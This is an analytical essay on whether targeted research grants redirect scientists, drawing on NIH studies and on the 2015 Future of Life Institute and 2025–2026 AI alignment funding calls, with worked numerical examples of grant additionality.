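Myers compared the text of each call with the abstracts of a scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine. For every topic, the algorithm multiplies the topic's weight in one text by its weight in the other, then adds up the results:

similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in text A × weight in text B)

A shared topic adds more to the similarity of two texts if they use it often and few other documents mention it. A topic that appears in 1 of every 10,000 documents adds 100 times as much as an equally prominent topic that appears in 1 of every 100. Two texts about the human microbiome therefore count as similar, while two that only mention DNA do not.

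The scores are hard to interpret on their own, so Myers gives examples. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. An average next project, judging by NIH applications, would be a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. The two differ in similarity by one standard deviation, which most people would consider a small change of subject.

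Scientists who ignored a call wrote no application, so nobody can observe how much they would have had to change their research to fit it. Myers predicted that change using data from the scientists who did apply. Those scientists may have applied because they saw an easy way to fit their work to the call, in which case the prediction is too low.

### The price of a small change

The main analysis covers about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Scientists applied in only 5.5 of every 10,000 pairings. The table shows how, in one version of the model, that rate changes with closeness and with the pot (the total money set aside for the call).

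| | Applications per 10,000 pairings |
|---|---|
| Average | 5.5 |
| Pot one standard deviation larger | 9.6 |
| Past work one standard deviation closer | 23 |

A larger pot also attracts more rivals, which puts some scientists off applying, so an analysis that ignores rivals underestimates how much scientists respond to money. Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the size of the pot and how close their work was to the call's subject. Myers then added up everyone else's chances to estimate how many rivals each scientist should expect, and adjusted for that number in the final model. The adjustment raised the estimated effect of a larger pot from 2.4 to 4.1 applications per 10,000.

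The cost of a change of subject comes from comparing the two effects. Closeness adds 17.5 applications per 10,000 and a larger pot adds 4.1:

17.5 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 4.3

A call would therefore need a pot about 4.3 standard deviations larger to attract scientists whose work is one standard deviation further from its subject. Other versions of the model that use the same units give figures from 3.2 to 5.6.

Myers expresses the result as a fourfold increase in expected funding. The draft's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year, which implies a starting grant of about $333,000 a year. Over a four-year grant, the increase is $4 million, the same figure Myers (2019) gives in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* for a 30 percent change of subject. NIH scientists often change subject by that much, but none of the agency's common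 grants pays close to $4 million.

Lecture slides by Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, put the elasticity at about 0.1. Here this means that 1 percent more expected money buys a 0.1 percent change in similarity. At that rate:

30% ÷ 0.1 = 300% more money, or four times the original amount

The fourfold figure assumes that each further step costs the same number of dollars. If the elasticity instead stayed at 0.1 throughout, each step would cost more than the last, and a 30 percent change would take about 35 times the original funding.

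The straight line also fits badly. It implies that a scientist one standard deviation further from a call than average has a negative chance of applying (5.5 − 17.5 = −12 per 10,000). The true relationship is sharply curved. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for closeness has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The estimate therefore mostly describes people who were already close. Almost nobody further away applied for the sums the NIH offered, so the data provide little evidence about what it would cost to attract them.

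### What the money has to make up for

The $4 million reflects more than the cost of equipment and training. Myers points out that the closeness of a scientist's work to the requested subject affects how much they can expect to win as well as what it costs them to apply. Suppose a specialist has a 30 percent chance of winning a $1.5 million grant and a newcomer has a 10 percent chance. The newcomer can expect to win $300,000 less, before counting the cost of learning the subject. A funder could remove that part of the barrier by reserving some grants for newcomers, without making any grant larger.

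The price of redirecting scientists also depends on their alternatives. Scientists who ignored an RFA could ask the NIH to fund what they were already doing. Redirecting people without that option would presumably cost less.

Myers also estimated switching costs from how much better RFAs paid than open competitions. If scientists could change subject freely, they would move to whichever competition offered more until the expected winnings were equal, so any lasting premium must compensate them for something. In their first year, targeted awards were about 9 percent larger than open awards in the same research area and year, and about 22 percent larger when comparing awards to the same scientist. According to the slides, targeted applications were also more likely to succeed, although in the sample used to study output their raw success rate was slightly lower, at 47 percent against 50 percent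 for open applications.

This premium may compensate scientists for more than distance. NIH staff told Myers that they use RFAs to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have neglected those areas because the questions looked unpromising or the results would be hard to publish. If so, part of the premium pays them for accepting a worse topic, and the cost of changing subject is lower than it appears.

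### What the winners of targeted grants publish

Myers measured the effect of winning by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners of targeted grants published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Dinerstein puts the increase in publications at 16 to 24 percent, well above the 7 percent that Jacob and Lefgren reported for ordinary R01s.

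According to the slides, targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. Winning a grant raised a measure of average journal impact by 6 to 8 percent for open grants and by 5 to 18 percent for targeted ones, depending on the adjustments. The two effects did not differ clearly under any of the adjustments.

In the published abstract, Myers suggests that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because it attracts more productive scientists. The raw averages support this only loosely. Applicants to targeted and open calls had both published about 17 papers as first or last author before applying. Afterwards, targeted applicants published 10.3 and open applicants 9.0, including those who weren't funded. But 60 percent of the targeted proposals involved human subjects, compared with 38 percent of the open ones, so the two groups were doing different kinds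 of research. Reviewers also gave the targeted proposals slightly worse scores.

Even if these scientists are more productive, science as a whole may gain nothing, because they would have been productive on other subjects too.

Lanser and van Dalen (2013), in *The Effects of Research Grants on Scientific Productivity and Utilisation*, studied the Dutch Technology Foundation, which spent about €80 million a year on applied research. Its open programme took competing proposals from all disciplines, while its thematic programmes covered set subjects and involved industry more. They found that winners in the thematic programmes published more, but found no evidence of a gain in the open programme. In Norway, Adda and colleagues found that open grants did at least as well as targeted ones.

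The Dutch result might mean that researchers with applied, subject-specific projects had fewer other sources of funding. Industrial partners might also have contributed staff, data or equipment.

Unlike the Dutch study, the NIH study measured whether scientists changed subject, but only through the words in their papers, so some of the change it found could be scientists describing the same work in different words.

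How long the change lasts is also uncertain. In 2019 Myers wrote that winners' extra output and their shift towards the call both faded after four to five years, but the 2024 slides describe the shift as persistent. The online appendix to the published article plots the effects for only the first five years, so it doesn't show what happened later. A funder would be unwise to assume that one grant keeps someone on a subject after the money runs out.

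### Why the nearest researchers apply

Most scientists who answer a call already do similar work, which limits how much the call can redirect research. Suppose two researchers would each write 10 papers in five years without a grant, but only one of them already works close to the call's subject.

| | Close to the subject | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the subject without the grant | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
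| Papers on the subject with the grant | 10 of 11 | 5 of 9 |
| Change in total papers | +1 | −1 |
| Change in papers on the subject | +2 | +4 |

The closer researcher looks like the better choice by total output and would probably write the more convincing proposal. But the other researcher adds twice as many papers on the subject, even after spending one paper's worth of time learning it. A call that selects people by their record on the subject will tend to choose the closer researcher.

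Targeted calls still led some scientists to change direction. According to the slides, RFA applications were less similar to their applicants' earlier work than open applications were. But in a study of grant size and length, Myers and Tham (2023) also concluded that a grant's design matters more for who applies than for what winners then do. They found researchers very unwilling to accept less money in return for a longer grant, so a funder that wants to attract people whose work is further from its topic probably has to offer more money rather than more time.

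Researchers who move far from their earlier work may also produce less valuable papers. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured the size of these moves and found that a paper's impact drops steeply as the distance grows, which they call the "pivot penalty". Nature Asia (2025) reports that the main analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, and that papers involving large moves were harder to publish and less likely to be among the most cited 5 percent. Research on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because demand for it was so high, but it also had less impact when the researchers came from distant fields.

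Researchers may be more likely to change subject when their work is going badly, which could explain some of this penalty. That explanation is less likely for moves into COVID-19 research, which drew in people from many fields at once. In the invented example, if the penalty more than halved the value of each of the second researcher's four extra papers, together they would be worth less than the first researcher's two.

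Funders also lose some control after the award. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* cites recent studies finding that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half of the time. These advances benefit science, but a funder interested in only one subject cannot count all of them as a return on its money.

### Who can afford to learn a new subject

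Researchers who change subject must spend time and money before they produce anything. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000. Suppose that moving a group to a new subject costs $200,000 in equipment and lost time. A $250,000 grant then leaves $50,000 for research, while a $1 million grant leaves $800,000. Splitting the $1 million into four $250,000 grants would fund four moves but only $200,000 of research. This weakens the Canadian teams' case for giving smaller grants to more people, at least when the recipients have to change subject.

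It also gives established groups an advantage. They can keep their staff on other grants while they learn, much as laboratories with several R01s did in Tham's study of late renewals. One member can learn a method and teach the rest. A professor can also put a new doctoral student on the subject, which moves part of the group without anyone abandoning earlier work. But a group that can pay for the move with other money may not have needed the grant to make it.

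The NIH data don't show early-career researchers changing subjects more readily, even though they have less invested in their old subject. New investigators made up 19.5 percent of applicants to targeted calls, compared with 25.9 percent of applicants to open competitions. They may have been just as willing to move but expected to lose to people with a record on the topic. Myers's appendix doesn't give separate switching costs by career stage, and the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found applies to both junior and senior researchers.

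Changing subject should be easier in fields that need little equipment. A computer scientist who answers an alignment call may not have to replace a laboratory, but would still need time to learn the literature and would risk losing to specialists. Myers knew of no grant meant purely to help scientists change the focus of their laboratories, since funders almost always expect the money to produce research. A small grant for that purpose could let a researcher learn the subject before competing with people who already know it, though nobody appears to have tested whether this would be a cheaper way to get researchers to switch than a larger research grant.

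## An early alignment call and its funder's verdict: the Future of Life Institute, 2015

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, opened the first formal call for research on AI safety. The businessman Elon Musk had just promised the institute $10 million. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years that would make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. The call covered more than alignment research. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

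The institute said it wanted its grants to be additional, paying for research that would "otherwise go unperformed" because it was too long-term, speculative or far from the mainstream for other funders. It told applicants that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for NSF grants. If Jacob and Lefgren are right about how funders compete, such unusual priorities should make grants more additional. Finalists also had to list all their current and pending grants and explain how the project fitted into their existing research. This gave reviewers some information about each finalist's other funding, which most of the studies of grant programmes lacked.

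The Future of Life Institute let anyone lead a project, including independent researchers and people in industry, according to its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015). Applicants did not need academic credentials or publications. They also did not need a record on the subject, because the institute hoped to attract newcomers as well as people whose work was already closest to it.

### Who received the money

*AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that about 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals, and 37 won grants, about one applicant in eight. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to $6.7 million.

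| Type of grant | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Projects at universities | 25 | $3.9 million |
| Projects at other non-profit organisations | 6 | $0.6 million |
| Project at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory | 1 | $0.2 million |
| Research centre on AI policy, led from Oxford | 1 | $1.5 million |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.4 million |

The six projects at other non-profits included two at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was already working on alignment.

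The list gives each winner's institution but not their rank, so it doesn't show how the money was split between professors and junior researchers. Some winners were certainly senior. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* describes a professor with a named chair at Stanford, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, describes an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes three more winners, all current or former presidents of leading AI associations. Together, these five received about $1 million, a fifth of the money for projects. Grant size is not a reliable guide to seniority, since Aiken received $100,813, well below the average project grant of about $149,000.

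### The projects below the line

Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to the call. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives its reasons. Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million, and Open Philanthropy thought that good proposals would go unfunded without more money. It expected some projects to find funding elsewhere if the institute rejected them, but doubted that most would.

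Open Philanthropy did not consider this a major concern, because it also wanted to build a new field and avoid discouraging talented applicants. Rejection can discourage applicants. In the Dutch scheme, those who narrowly missed a grant were much less likely to apply for the next one than those who narrowly won.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the results. About eight of the 37 projects, the call's marginal grants, had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Its money comes to about $148,000 for each of these eight, almost exactly the average project grant. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The review gives no such count for the other 29, so it is impossible to tell whether the marginal projects did worse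 than average.

Open Philanthropy was not certain that even these eight had depended on its money. The institute might have funded some of them anyway by reducing the size of other grants, in which case some of the extra money paid for larger budgets for those other grants.

Open Philanthropy also influenced the choice of projects through Dario Amodei, one of its scientific advisers, who sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which 10 advanced and four eventually won grants. It thought those four would probably have failed in the first round without him. But the budget was limited, so they may have displaced other finalists.

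### Which projects would have happened anyway

The review sorts most of the projects into groups without naming them. One group contains people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, some of whose members were already working on risks from AI. Another contains two grants to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, and its summer programme. In the table, the groups are assumed not to overlap.

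| Group | Grants | Would similar work have happened without the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | No judgement |
| Not described | 8 | No judgement |

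Open Philanthropy said it might have been interested in funding the nine promising projects itself. This is slightly inconsistent with its view that they were unlikely to have happened without the call, since Open Philanthropy might then have funded them. Presumably it meant that nobody else would have paid for them in 2015. It thought it probably would not have wanted to fund the six policy projects.

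These judgements don't settle what share of all the projects was additional. If "unlikely" means a 20 percent chance of happening anyway and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the nine promising projects count as 7.2 additional projects (9 × 0.8) and the eight in the effective altruism community as 3.2 (8 × 0.4), for a total of 10.4 out of 17. The share for the whole call then ranges from 28 percent, if none of the other 20 projects was additional, to 82 percent, if all of them were.

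The share of the money could also differ, because the Oxford research centre alone received 22 percent of it and the review does not specify which group the centre belongs to.

### Insiders and professors

If the groups are right, some of the grants that made the least difference went to committed insiders. That complicates the idea that a funder gets the least for its money from established academics. The nine promising projects probably include several by university computer scientists, because the insiders and most of the policy researchers are in separate groups. A grant can bring a computer scientist with no previous interest in safety into the field, but it can only help someone who already works on safety full time to do more.

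A grant may still help insiders do a lot more, because they may want to continue a project but be unable to pay for it. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that her small forecasting project had $8,700 from an Oxford institute to last until September 2015. The call's $49,310 then paid for roughly another year of a part-time researcher's work. Another donor might have stepped in, but without one the project would have had to shrink or rely on unpaid work. Open Philanthropy's phrase about insiders pursuing "similar projects" leaves open whether they would have done so on the same scale.

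Open Philanthropy also knew the insiders much better than it knew the professors. GiveWell disclosed that its staff included friends and former colleagues of several applicants. Those staff were well placed to guess what the applicants would do without a grant. They probably knew much less about what a professor at Stanford or Michigan would do, and could easily have missed other funding or existing plans. This difference in knowledge may explain part of the contrast between the groups.

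Established academics can also affect other funders. Open Philanthropy reported that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who won the largest project grant, had argued for similar language in an NSF call for proposals. It concluded that academics like him had more influence on government agencies than it had expected. A doctoral student could hardly have done the same. But an NSF official had approached Russell partly because of an open letter that the institute published before the grants, so the grant may not have contributed.

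### Old work under a new name

The main danger in funding professors is that they will relabel their existing work to fit the grant. The Future of Life Institute had anticipated this on its question-and-answer page, where an imaginary applicant hopes to repackage a mainstream AI research programme. The institute replies that it would not fund such proposals, or renew them if it had funded them by mistake.

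By 2017 Open Philanthropy had nevertheless become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally address safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. It did not say how many of the 37 projects it suspected of this, or whether it had confirmed any case. The review leaves eight projects undescribed, and several of those could be such cases.

The papers do not settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists one on how to train AI systems so that human interruptions do not distort what they learn, which is plainly safety research. Another, from Russell's grant, speeds up planning by grouping similar situations, which lets an AI system look further ahead. Taken alone, that looks like the capability work that the call excluded. But Russell's group also used its grant to study how machines can infer human values, and a paper may credit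 a grant that paid for only a small part of it. A funder would have to compare a group's research before and after the award to know whether anything had changed.

The size of the grants may have made relabelling more likely. The institute had advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but later emailed finalists that smaller budgets would improve their chances and that $100,000 projects were the most likely to succeed. Ten of the 32 project grants came in below $100,000. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost.

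A university group therefore had to combine such a grant with other money to put even one student on the project full time. Suppose a student costs $80,000 a year, and the professor uses $60,000 from this grant and $20,000 from another. If the student would otherwise have worked on something unrelated, the funder gets a full year of safety research for three quarters of its cost. If the student would have done the same research anyway, the grant adds no safety research, and the professor has $60,000 to spend on other things.

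Researchers with projects already running can accept a small grant more easily than those who need to hire someone and learn a new subject. Pressure to cut budgets may therefore have favored existing work. GiveWell reported that several applicants considered withdrawing over the budgets and the effort of applying, though those it spoke to stayed in. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, perhaps partly for this reason, but Open Philanthropy never found out why.

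### How much the review can show

Open Philanthropy said it had low confidence in its judgements of the nine promising projects and the six policy projects because it had not evaluated them in depth. Daniel Dewey, whose views the review reports, had helped the institute run the call before he joined Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. These ties would tend to make a review kinder, so the doubts about additionality are more believable and the favourable verdicts deserve more caution.

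The review has no comparison group. Its count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended comes from the institute, and includes whatever they would have done anyway. The Future of Life Institute had spent about $4.8 million on research grants by the end of 2016, so grantees produced about 9 papers per million dollars. That rate is close to the one for NIH research grants, whose holders would probably have published nearly as many papers without the money.

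The review also does not break down its results by career stage, so readers cannot tell whether a professor's project was more or less likely to happen anyway than a doctoral student's. They cannot work this out by matching the verdicts to the award list either, because the review does not name the projects.

The rejected finalists could have been compared with the winners. The two groups were about the same size, and reviewers had already judged the rejected finalists stronger than most applicants. The share of each person's papers that dealt with safety, before and after the decision, would have been a more useful measure than total output, because groups this small could reveal only a very large gain in output. Most newcomers would have started with a share near zero, so even a modest shift toward safety might have been visible, provided that someone read the papers to check that more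 than the wording had changed.

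## The alignment calls of 2025 and 2026

Researchers could apply for far more alignment funding in 2025 and 2026 than in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call. The Alignment Project, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, awarded £27 million (about $36 million), roughly five times as much as the 2015 call. Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million for a call in early 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million in a first round and opened a second in 2026 with much larger grants.

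The Alignment Project named its winners only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge these calls by their results. For now, any estimate of how much new alignment work the calls paid for depends on who won, what the rules encouraged, and how well evidence from other sciences applies to alignment.

### Who could apply

The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 to researchers at any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team in the world, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Most projects were expected to last 6 to 24 months. In its official notice, *The Alignment Project*, the UK government welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject, including those from fields where no one had ever considered it.

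The detailed rules were less open to newcomers and junior researchers. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host institution for the whole grant. That excluded most doctoral students from leading a project, as well as postdoctoral researchers whose contracts would end before the grant did. Applicants who could not show that they had delivered work in the field were less likely to win. The grants did not cover training, because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

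Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas, such as whether AI systems pretend to share their developers' goals during training. Applicants first submitted a 300-word summary, and Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply. It offered money for computing, single projects, new research organisations, and academics setting up their first laboratory.

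Schmidt Sciences' second call, which closed in May 2026, was open to researchers at universities, national laboratories and non-profits worldwide. Schmidt Sciences preferred proposals from several laboratories working together and was most interested in grants over $1 million. Both preferences suit established groups better than researchers who have just finished a doctorate.

| | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy | Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
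|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £27 million | About $40 million planned | $10 million | No total given |
| Size of grants | £50,000 to £1 million | $50,000 to $5 million | About $370,000 on average | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million |
| Awards | 60 | Apparently unpublished | 27 | Apparently not yet announced |

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project's awards and promised a second round for the summer of 2026. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

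### Who won

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The average grant was £450,000, about four times the average project grant in 2015. A grant of that size can pay for several people for a year, so a professor should be able to put one student on the project without adding other money, which many of the 2015 winners could not do.

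The institute's announcement describes three of the projects, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more.

| Project | Who leads it or takes part |
|---|---|
| An AI system that is safe by design | LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded |
| Economic theory for controlling AI | Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT), who both hold named chairs |
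| More predictable AI training | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) |
| A mathematical model of how training produces misaligned AI | Ben Van Roy, professor at Stanford |
| Data that reflect people's honest preferences | John Duchi, associate professor at Stanford, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari |

Established researchers are prominent in all five projects, but these are only 8 percent of the awards. Funders and universities tend to publicise their best-known winners, so the other 55 projects may have much more junior leaders.

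The named winners of Schmidt Sciences' first round show a similar pattern. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) names Bengio, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, adds two computer scientists at the University of Illinois but doesn't give their exact ranks. Kang's project tests whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, and Adams connects it to Kang's existing work on cybersecurity. The grant might have greatly expanded that work, or paid for research he would have done anyway.

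Funders can choose a different mix of early-career and senior researchers. Schmidt Sciences also runs AI2050, a fellowship programme for research on making AI benefit society, with separate awards for each group. Schmidt Sciences (2025) named 21 early-career and 7 senior fellows in November 2025, while ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports 22 early-career and 6 senior fellows for the 2026 group.

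Some leading researchers have several sources of alignment funding. Bengio won a grant in Schmidt Sciences' first round, and his non-profit then won one from the Alignment Project. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Ganguli among the recipients of an earlier $16.6 million round that Open Philanthropy had recommended. These researchers may have had good fallback funding, like many R01 applicants. But Ganguli's second grant could also mean the first had a lasting effect on what he studies, which is what a funder would want.

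### Quantity plus redirection

Suppose a researcher would write Y0 papers without a grant, with a share a0 of them on alignment. With the grant, she writes Y1 papers, with a share a1 on alignment. The grant then adds:

added alignment papers = Y1a1 − Y0a0

Subtracting Y0a1 and adding it back divides this into two parts:

added alignment papers = (Y1 − Y0)a1 + Y0(a1 − a0)

The first part is the gain in quantity, and the second is redirection. The paper counts below are rounded from Jacob and Lefgren's NIH results, where a research grant and a postdoctoral fellowship each added about one paper. The alignment shares are invented.

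| | Papers | Alignment share | Quantity | Redirection | Added alignment papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who shifts a little | 14 → 15 | 10% → 20% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Postdoc who moves into alignment | 5 → 6 | 10% → 80% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Professor whose share stays the same | 14 → 15 | 20% → 20% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Postdoc who already works on alignment | 5 → 6 | 80% → 80% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

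The postdoc who changes subject adds more than 20 times as much alignment work as the professor who does not, but a study of total output would find the same effect for all four people, one extra paper. For anyone who changes subject, most of the gain in alignment work comes from redirection.

The split between quantity and redirection is partly a matter of convention. The formula counts the extra paper at the new share. For the postdoc who changes subject, counting it at the old share would move 0.7 papers from quantity to redirection and leave the total at 4.3.

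What people would have worked on without the grant can matter more than their career stage, so the example doesn't show that postdocs are always the better choice. A professor writes so many papers that she could match the gain of 4.3 by raising her alignment share from 10 to 38 percent (15 × 0.38 − 14 × 0.10 = 4.3). The postdoc who would have worked on alignment anyway adds only half as much as the professor who shifts by 10 percentage points. Open Philanthropy raised the same issue in its 2017 review, when it judged that committed insiders would probably have pursued similar projects anyway.

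Relabelling can make the third row look like the first. Suppose a fifth of a professor's work has always been relevant to alignment, but she used the term in only half of that work. After winning the grant, she describes all of it as alignment research. A funder that searches her papers for the word would see alignment's share of her work rise from 10 to 20 percent and credit the grant with 1.6 additional alignment papers, when the true figure is 0.2.

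### Computing power and the pull of industry

The NIH results might underestimate what alignment grants add because experiments on large AI models need a lot of computing power. Schmidt Sciences argued in its 2025 announcement that university researchers lack the resources to contribute effectively. The Alignment Project offered cloud computing for experiments that academics could not usually afford. If a professor's other grants cannot pay for an experiment, it depends on the award, even if her laboratory is otherwise well funded.

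This argument doesn't apply to every project. Economic theory and mathematical models of misalignment need much less computing power than tests on large models. Some researchers can also get computing power from other sources. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on AI models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

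Computing costs also weaken the financial case for funding junior researchers, which depends in large part on their low salaries. Suppose the postdoc who moves into alignment costs $200,000 and the professor who shifts a little toward it costs $600,000. The postdoc then adds 21.5 alignment papers per million dollars, about eight times the professor's 2.7. If each project also needs $400,000 of computing, the postdoc adds 7.2 papers per million dollars, only four and a half times the professor's 1.6.

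AI companies also complicate the comparison because they compete for the same people. Open Philanthropy told applicants they could request money to start a university lab even if they might go into industry instead. Most biomedical postdocs in Jacob and Lefgren's data probably had no comparable alternative.

The effect on additionality depends on the job the researcher would otherwise take. A postdoc who would join a company and do no alignment research has a baseline of zero, so a grant that leads to six papers, 80 percent of them on alignment, adds 4.8 alignment papers. If she would instead join the company's alignment team and do the equivalent of four alignment papers, the grant adds only 0.8. She might get less done at a university if the company would have given her better models and more computing power. Companies do not publish everything they learn, so a count of papers would miss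 some of the work she would have done at the company and overstate what the grant added.

Professors can also leave for industry. But a permanent job gives them more reason to stay, so the NIH estimate of their total output is a better guide than the estimate for postdocs. A funder who wants to know what a junior applicant would do without a grant should ask about job offers as well as other grants.

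### Few alignment funders, many science funders

Jacob and Lefgren's account of competing funders suggests that an alignment grant should be unusually likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen, because few organisations want to fund the same research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, and describes it as the largest philanthropic funder of this research. Transformer is an AI news publication that receives most of its own funding from Open Philanthropy. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down that year had few obvious alternative funders.

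Researchers have had more sources of funding to choose from since then. Besides the three calls, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, whose work includes detecting AI agents that scheme against their users. The AI Security Institute also told unsuccessful applicants to two of its other programmes that they could reuse their proposals for the Alignment Project. This gives them a fallback, so whether they won the earlier award matters less.

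However, applicants have fewer separate chances than the number of funders suggests. Sixteen organisations support the Alignment Project, including Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI and Anthropic. An applicant rejected there lost a single competition that many of the likely funders had joined, although each funder could apply its own criteria. The funders also share advisers. Schmidt Sciences (2025) notes that Kolter, one of its grantees, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as does Bengio. Funders who take advice from the same people may favour the same research, which would make applicants whom those people rate highly more likely to find replacement funding and everyone else less likely.

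A shortage of alignment money also affects professors and junior researchers differently. A professor who loses an alignment competition can still win grants for her other subjects, so she will probably write nearly as many papers as before, but fewer on alignment. For her, an alignment grant may well raise total output only slightly, as an R01 does, while still usefully influencing her choice of subject. A postdoc who wants to work only on alignment may have no other subject to return to. If he would otherwise leave research, a grant could have a large effect on both the number of papers he writes and their subject.

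Redirecting professors may still be expensive, as Myers found it was for biomedical scientists. Nobody appears to have measured the cost for computer scientists, economists or mathematicians, and it probably differs a great deal among them. A statistician who studies how to learn from human ratings already works on a problem close to alignment, while an economist who designs auctions would have more to learn.

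### The grant cancellations of 2025

Most of the studies of NIH grants cover a period when the agency usually honoured its awards. In early 2025 it unexpectedly cancelled 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, or about $1.1 million per grant, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used public records. The cancellations disproportionately affected women and early-career researchers, who in this study included assistant professors as well as postdocs and students. Women's projects were smaller on average but had a larger share of their money left to spend.

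These cuts should make a new grant more valuable to American researchers than the older studies suggest. Applicants who are turned down are less likely to get money from the NIH, and colleagues who have lost their grants cannot keep them employed. Universities that are already rescuing cancelled projects have less to spare. Early-career researchers have probably lost the most fallback funding, which strengthens the case for supporting them.

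But the cancelled grants were mostly in biomedical research, and many alignment researchers work in computer science or mathematics. The direct effect should be largest in fields such as cognitive science and neuroscience, where some researchers could do alignment work. Oliveira and colleagues also warn that they cannot tell from their records what happened to the researchers afterwards.

A grant that rescues a laboratory may not add much alignment work. Suppose a professor has lost a grant and will write 10 papers instead of 14, with 10 percent of them on alignment. An alignment grant brings her back to 14. If her alignment share stays at 10 percent, the grant adds four papers in total but only 0.4 alignment papers. If the share rises to 20 percent, it adds 1.8 alignment papers, hardly more than the 1.6 in the original example.

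Researchers who need money urgently also have a stronger reason to relabel their existing work as alignment research. A neuroscientist whose grant was cancelled might describe her work on decision-making as a study of how AI systems form goals. An alignment grant might then keep her laboratory open without advancing alignment. When researchers have less fallback funding, a grant is therefore more likely to add research, but it is harder for an alignment funder to tell whether that research will help alignment.

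### The people a professor hires

Comparing a professor with a postdoc can mislead because a professor's grant often pays for postdocs. The Alignment Project covered the salaries of postdocs and doctoral students, and the AI Security Institute had no preference between paying them and paying for the professor's own time. Two grants of £450,000, one to a professor and one to a junior researcher, could employ similar people to do similar work.

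When a grant pays for staff, the funder needs to know what those people would have done otherwise. Suppose a professor hires a postdoc who would have gone into another field, and they write five alignment papers together. The grant has added five alignment papers, even though the professor's own work has barely changed. If she instead uses the money to pay a postdoc who would have done the same research on another grant, it adds nothing directly.

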